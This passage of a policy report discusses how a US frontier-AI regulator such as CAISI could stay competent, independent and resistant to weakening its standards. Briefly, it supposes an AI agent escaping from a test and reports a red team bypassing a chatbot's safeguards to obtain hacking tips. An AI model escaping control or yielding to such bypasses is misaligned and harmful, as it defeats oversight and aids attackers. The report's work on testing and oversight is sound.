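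An agency's burden of proof matters at least as much as how often it must review its rules. A duty to review would not have saved OSHA's 1989 limits, because the court objected to the evidence for them. GAO contrasts OSHA with an EPA program for 187 hazardous pollutants. Congress listed those pollutants, so the EPA can base its first standards on available technology without proving that each pollutant is dangerous.

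Congress could treat AI risks similarly. An agency that had to calculate the danger remaining under an old hacking test before replacing the test would probably fail, since nobody can yet measure that danger well. The statute could instead name AI-enabled hacking as a risk and require the agency only to show that the new test is more informative. The drawback is that developers would sometimes have to run tests that turn out to be useless.

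Having few companies to regulate should make revision easier. OSHA covers nearly every industry and has to ask employers' permission for most of its research visits. The federal mine safety agency regulates a single industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, and its officials told GAO that this keeps their knowledge current. The agency had issued five emergency standards since 1987 without a legal challenge. An AI agency with examiners inside a few developers would resemble the mine agency more than OSHA.

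The small number of companies is a disadvantage if they also write the standards. NERC's voters include large customers and companies with different interests, yet its standards have sometimes been slow or weak. In a ballot of AI developers, three or four companies might be able to block a rule. FERC cannot write a standard itself when the industry's draft is late or inadequate, and an AI regulator that copied the grid system would need that power. The 90-day order on substations is worth copying unchanged. After the July breach of Hugging Face, a commission able to issue such an order could have requested a containment standard due by October.

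The air quality lawsuits suggest that the no-backsliding rule in the model clause could also help enforce review deadlines. Environmental groups have let late reviews go unchallenged because a new decision might be less protective than the old limit. If the law barred the agency from reducing protection, AI safety groups could sue over a late review with much less risk of getting a weaker standard. A court might still let the agency keep an outdated standard, but the agency would at least have to examine the evidence and give its reasons.

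OSHA lost 428 limits in a dispute over 23 of them. An agency that updates tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control in one rule could likewise lose all three if a court rejects one. It could adopt them as separate rules, or explain in the rule why each part should stay in force if a court rejects another. Either would take some extra work, but far less than repeating the whole update.

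The FTC's experience supports letting states try requirements first, since the commission could see how New York's rules worked before it imposed similar ones nationally. But encryption and multi-factor authentication were mature, widely sold products by 2021, and the same product could protect a car dealer and a tax preparer. AI developers have few safeguards of that kind. Logging, access controls and the protection of model weights come closest, so an agency could specify those early, but it would have less basis for choosing one method of preventing a model from escaping human control.

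Accident investigation may transfer best to AI, because it depends on incidents rather than on a reliable measure of capability. When an AI agent escapes from a test, investigators can work out which barrier failed even if nobody agrees on how capable the model was. AI investigators would have to work faster than aviation investigators, who often take a year or more over a major accident. The aircraft type is usually still flying by then, but a developer may already have replaced the AI model.

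## What would keep the agency competent, independent and unwilling to weaken the rules?

To investigate an escaped AI agent within weeks, a government needs staff who understand the AI model and can access the developer's records. It needs similar staff to choose tests and judge whether a safeguard is adequate. An agency with every power in the model clause could still fail because it has too few such staff, relies too much on the companies it regulates, or faces a president who wants weaker rules.

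### Does the government have enough skill?

CAISI is the federal body closest to the job, but it is small, even compared with the British institute that does similar work.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $10 million | Six to eight times as much |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | About 100 |
| Power to make developers hand over models | None | None |

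Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's budget at "almost six times" CAISI's, while Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has roughly 100 employees. Transformer says this is more than three times CAISI's staff, so CAISI probably has about 30 people.

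The difference seems to affect results. According to Transformer, the safety reports published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The Star reports that the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team shares such findings with the companies so they can fix the problems.

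This comparison may be unfair to CAISI. CAISI announced in May that its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. Companies might leave findings from those tests out of public documents. But outsiders have little else to judge CAISI by, because it has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job in April 2026, but lost it after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, and the administration did not say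 why. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

CAISI also has no permanent legal basis. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write it into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

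Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to provide the money separately. Critics make a similar point about the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but appropriate nothing for the office. This is normal, since Congress usually funds agencies through separate spending laws. But the office would have its duties from the start and might wait a year or more for the staff to perform them.

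Suppose each specialist costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and support (an invented figure). A budget of $10 million would pay for 25 specialists, $20 million for 50, and $100 million for 250. The committee's bill would double CAISI's size but still leave it much smaller than the British institute.

Money may not be enough, either. Khan expects that even at $100 million a year, the main difficulties would be hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and building secure facilities for classified work. The special hiring powers that OpenAI proposed for CAISI would let it recruit faster but not match the companies' pay. Khan also warns against giving a new institution several unfamiliar jobs at once, because testing models, writing standards and certifying private assessors all require the same few people.

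One way to keep the agency competent is to start with a narrow job. There are only about five frontier developers, so Khan thinks the government could examine them itself, perhaps sooner than it could build up and certify a private industry to do it. Even if private verifiers later took over most examinations, Americans for Responsible Innovation would have federal staff keep doing some in every area of risk. Otherwise the agency could become unable to tell when a verifier had made a mistake.

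Skilled staff also need access to the models. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still could not use it, according to IFP, a think tank that wants the government to build up this kind of expertise.

### Capture by industry

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public, and it doesn't require bribery. Khan argues that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology. In frontier AI, developers usually know the most.

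To write a rule on automated AI research, an agency would need to measure how much of a company's research AI systems do, but only the company has the records. Most of the people best able to interpret those records have worked for a developer. The companies have also already thought about how to measure automation, so the agency will probably start from their proposals. That matters because, in Khan's words, "whoever defines the [recursive self-improvement] benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". For example, a company might suggest counting the share of research decisions that AI makes without a person's approval. If its AI writes nearly all the code but people still sign off on each experiment, the company will score low and avoid the strictest duties. The proposal may be sincere and even sensible, but the company will still have helped decide whether those duties apply to it.

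CAISI depends on companies more than most regulators do, because they lend it their models voluntarily. If it published an embarrassing result, the developer could decline to share the next model. Its official mission also includes promoting the industry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page for the renamed body, describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" in government and gives it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. If CAISI became a regulator, Congress would have good reason to move the promotional work elsewhere.

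All this shows that the conditions for capture exist, but not that capture has happened. Critics told the Associated Press they worried that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry, though the article gives no example of an altered finding.

The usual remedies deal with money, staff and secrecy. When a developer pays its verifier directly, the verifier risks losing a client each time it reports a failure. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the verifiers. The group also proposes capping the share of a verifier's income that can come from one developer.

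The fund helps only if the developer can't punish the verifier in other ways. Under the same plan, developers would still choose at least one of their examiners once private verifiers took part, so a strict verifier could lose work even though the government paid it. To limit this, the government or a verifier it assigned would examine the same risk, and the regulator would investigate if the two results differed markedly. The income cap is harder to apply in such a small market. If a verifier's only clients were the five frontier developers and it earned the same from each, each would provide 20% of its income, so it could meet a 10% cap only by finding other kinds of client.

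Fees can also make the agency itself dependent on the industry. The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992. Congress renews the arrangement every five years after the agency and the industry negotiate its terms, which include targets for how fast the agency must finish its reviews. An AI agency that relied on fees could come under similar pressure to approve models quickly. Congress could avoid this by setting the fees in law and not tying them to the number of models the agency clears.

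Whether to limit staff moves between the agency and industry is a harder choice. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be gentle with it now. A cooling-off period, which makes former officials wait before joining a company they oversaw, weakens that incentive but also discourages good applicants. OpenAI wants AI researchers to serve temporary tours of duty in government, but a researcher who served for one year and then had to wait two more before returning to industry would lose three years of a career there.

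UK AISI could not have hired several of its leaders under a strict ban on hiring from industry. It says its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Khan considers such moves close to unavoidable. She recommends that officials recuse themselves from decisions about former employers, and that the agency keep them off work where they have a conflict of interest. A long cooling-off period would make sense only for the officials who decide how strict a standard is, with a shorter one for the engineers who run the tests.

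Written rules on conflicts of interest would also protect staff from arbitrary treatment. Burns lost his job even though he had sold or surrendered his stake in Anthropic, as a typical ethics rule would require. A published rule would have applied equally to someone from a company on better terms with the White House.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would also rotate the teams that examine each developer. This stops examiners from growing too friendly with a company, but they take their knowledge of the company with them when they leave. If a team needs six months to understand a developer's systems and moves on after twelve, it spends half its time learning. Replacing a third of the team each year would keep some of that knowledge.

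The easiest remedy is to require the agency to publish its reasons. If it must publish its test methods, the evidence it received and its answers to objections, outside researchers can see where a standard came from. An agency that copied a developer's proposal would have to explain why that proposal was better than the alternatives. Khan also wants independent researchers to validate the methods and the public body to have the final say over the text.

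Some details could help an attacker or reveal a trade secret if published. The agency could put these in a confidential annex for courts, congressional committees and a few cleared researchers. Large companies can afford to send far more comments than academics or campaigners, so an open process does not guarantee balanced advice. A small budget for independent reviewers would help, since a critic needs time and access to a model to challenge a developer's evidence.

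### Control by the president

An agency that resists the companies can still come under pressure from the White House. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

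The administration has a reasonable argument for the move. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Others think the move might bring CAISI more influence and money. In July it was missing from the list of participants in a White House initiative on AI and cybersecurity, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, so its old position had not given it much influence.

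Critics fear that political officials will decide which findings the public hears about, and they already have some reason to complain of secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. In June the government had blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, citing national security, before the Commerce Secretary said the company had dealt with the concerns. Without published criteria, outsiders had no good way to judge whether the administration's quarrel with Anthropic had influenced the decision.

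Congress's standard way to protect regulators from this kind of pressure used to be limiting the president's power to dismiss them. The 1914 law that created the FTC let a president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without citing any of these grounds. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ended such protection for agency officials. A year earlier it had set the Federal Reserve apart because of its unusual structure and history, but a new AI regulator could hardly claim that history.

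The ruling changes little for an agency inside the Commerce Department, whose head the president could always dismiss. It matters more to people who prefer an independent AI commission like the old FTC. Congress could still create one with several members and fixed terms, but a president who disliked a planned safety standard could remove the members who supported it.

A private body would be harder for a president to control. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led organization to oversee frontier AI, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. But such a body would depend more on the industry. A government agency would also have to approve its standards before they could safely bind anyone, so the president would keep some influence.

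Congress can still establish an agency by statute and set its duties and deadlines. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, was instead set up in 2022 under an executive order. It published a respected report on a breach at Microsoft, but in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress created by statute, has investigated accidents since 1967 under presidents of both parties.

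A statute could also require the agency's technical staff to publish their findings before political officials decide what to do about them. Suppose CAISI found that a model could take over a defended network, and the Commerce Secretary let the company release it anyway. The Secretary might have good reasons, such as the model's value for defence, but voters and legislators would at least know that the decision went against the test result. If the findings were too sensitive to publish, the staff could send them to congressional committees and the White House at the same time.

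Early publication leaves the decision with the president's appointees and only stops them from hiding the evidence. This answers much of the objection some people will raise, that an elected president should control policy on such an important technology and that independent experts are accountable to nobody.

### When updating means weakening

An agency that may replace a standard with a stricter one can usually replace it with a weaker one by the same procedure, as long as it gives good reasons. The fast procedures that help an agency keep up with AI therefore also let it weaken its rules quickly. If officials can add a harder hacking test to the approved list in two months, their successors can swap it for an easier one in the same time.

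A no-backsliding rule blocks an agency from weakening its standards, and American law already has one that works. Since 1987, Congress has forbidden the Energy Department to lower the minimum efficiency of many household appliances. In January 2001, the department raised the minimum rating for central air conditioners from 10 to 13. A new administration took office that month and later tried to reduce it to 12. In *NRDC v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the law did not allow the reduction.

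The case for such a rule in AI draws on developers' changes to their own standards. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. A new version of its policy, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for improving safety and regular risk reports.

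Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. It also thought that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. These reasons are serious, but they also show why a voluntary promise is weak protection, since a company may abandon it when keeping it would hurt its business.

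A rule that binds every American developer removes much of Anthropic's difficulty, because its domestic competitors would have to stop too, though foreign developers might not. If a Chinese company caught up, American companies would ask for relief from their duties. A no-backsliding rule would prevent the agency from granting it, so only Congress could. Supporters of the no-backsliding rule would say that such a large decision belongs with Congress, while opponents would object that Congress acts slowly.

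A simple ban on relaxing any requirement would also keep requirements that turn out to be useless. A duty to run SWE-bench Verified would have been one. If the agency added new tests at every review and could never drop an old one, safety staff would spend more and more of their time producing results that nobody needed.

The no-backsliding rule could also make officials too cautious. If they know they can't undo a strict standard, they may choose a weaker one, especially when the evidence is limited. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the agency label a new standard provisional for its first 12 months and exempting it from the rule during that time. But an agency might label every standard provisional so that it could weaken them later, so the law should allow this only once for each standard.

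### Can anyone measure the safety margin?

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would protect the public's safety margin rather than any particular method, which is meant to avoid locking in useless requirements. However, it does not say how to measure that margin, whereas the court in the air conditioner case only had to compare efficiency ratings of 12 and 13.

One way to think about the margin for hacking is to estimate the damage that misuse would cause:

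expected damage = attempts × share that succeed × average damage per success

The figures below are invented.

| | First cycle | Next cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to misuse the model | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that the safeguards block | 95% | 98% |
| Average damage per success | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected damage | $500,000 | $6 million |

The safeguards now let through 2% of attempts instead of 5%. But the expected damage is twelve times as large, because more people are trying and each success does more harm with a more capable model.

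If the "margin" means how well the safeguards perform, the agency has obeyed the rule even though the public is less safe. If it means the public's exposure to harm, the agency has to bring the expected damage back down to $500,000, which would require developers to block more than 99.8% of attempts. If nobody could do that, the rule would effectively ban the release of the new model. A statute should specify which meaning applies, because the two lead to very different duties.

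Exposure to harm is closer to what people care about, but the agency could not measure it well because it would have to guess how many people will try to misuse a model and how much damage they will do. For biological weapons or loss of control, where there may be no past cases, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Performance is easier to measure, though still not simple. A safeguard that blocks 98% of last year's attacks may block only 80% of this year's. The agency could instead measure how long a skilled red team needs to get past the safeguards. The British institute needed six hours with OpenAI's chatbot. That time also depends on the attackers, and could fall to three hours next year because the team has better tools, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

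The agency can avoid some of these problems by comparing safeguards directly. Before replacing a requirement with a less demanding one, it would test both safeguards on the same model against the same current attacks, and an outside laboratory would repeat the tests. If the new safeguard blocked at least as many attacks, the agency could make the change without calculating the total risk. The comparison would not prevent the increase shown in the table, which comes from a more capable model and more attackers, so the agency would still need its ordinary duty to keep standards adequate.

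For dangers without a good test, such as loss of control, the agency would have to rely on expert judgment. The law could put the burden of proof on whoever wants to relax a safety requirement, and could let the agency drop one after independent scientists publish a finding that it protects nobody. A determined administration might still choose scientists who agreed with it, and judges would be reluctant to overrule the administration on a technical question.

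No-backsliding rules also restrict only changes to a standard's text. An administration that could not rewrite the standard could still cut the number of examiners or stop penalizing violations. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress could also let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards, as it has done in some consumer protection laws. A state could then sue a developer that skipped a required test even if the federal agency had decided not to act.
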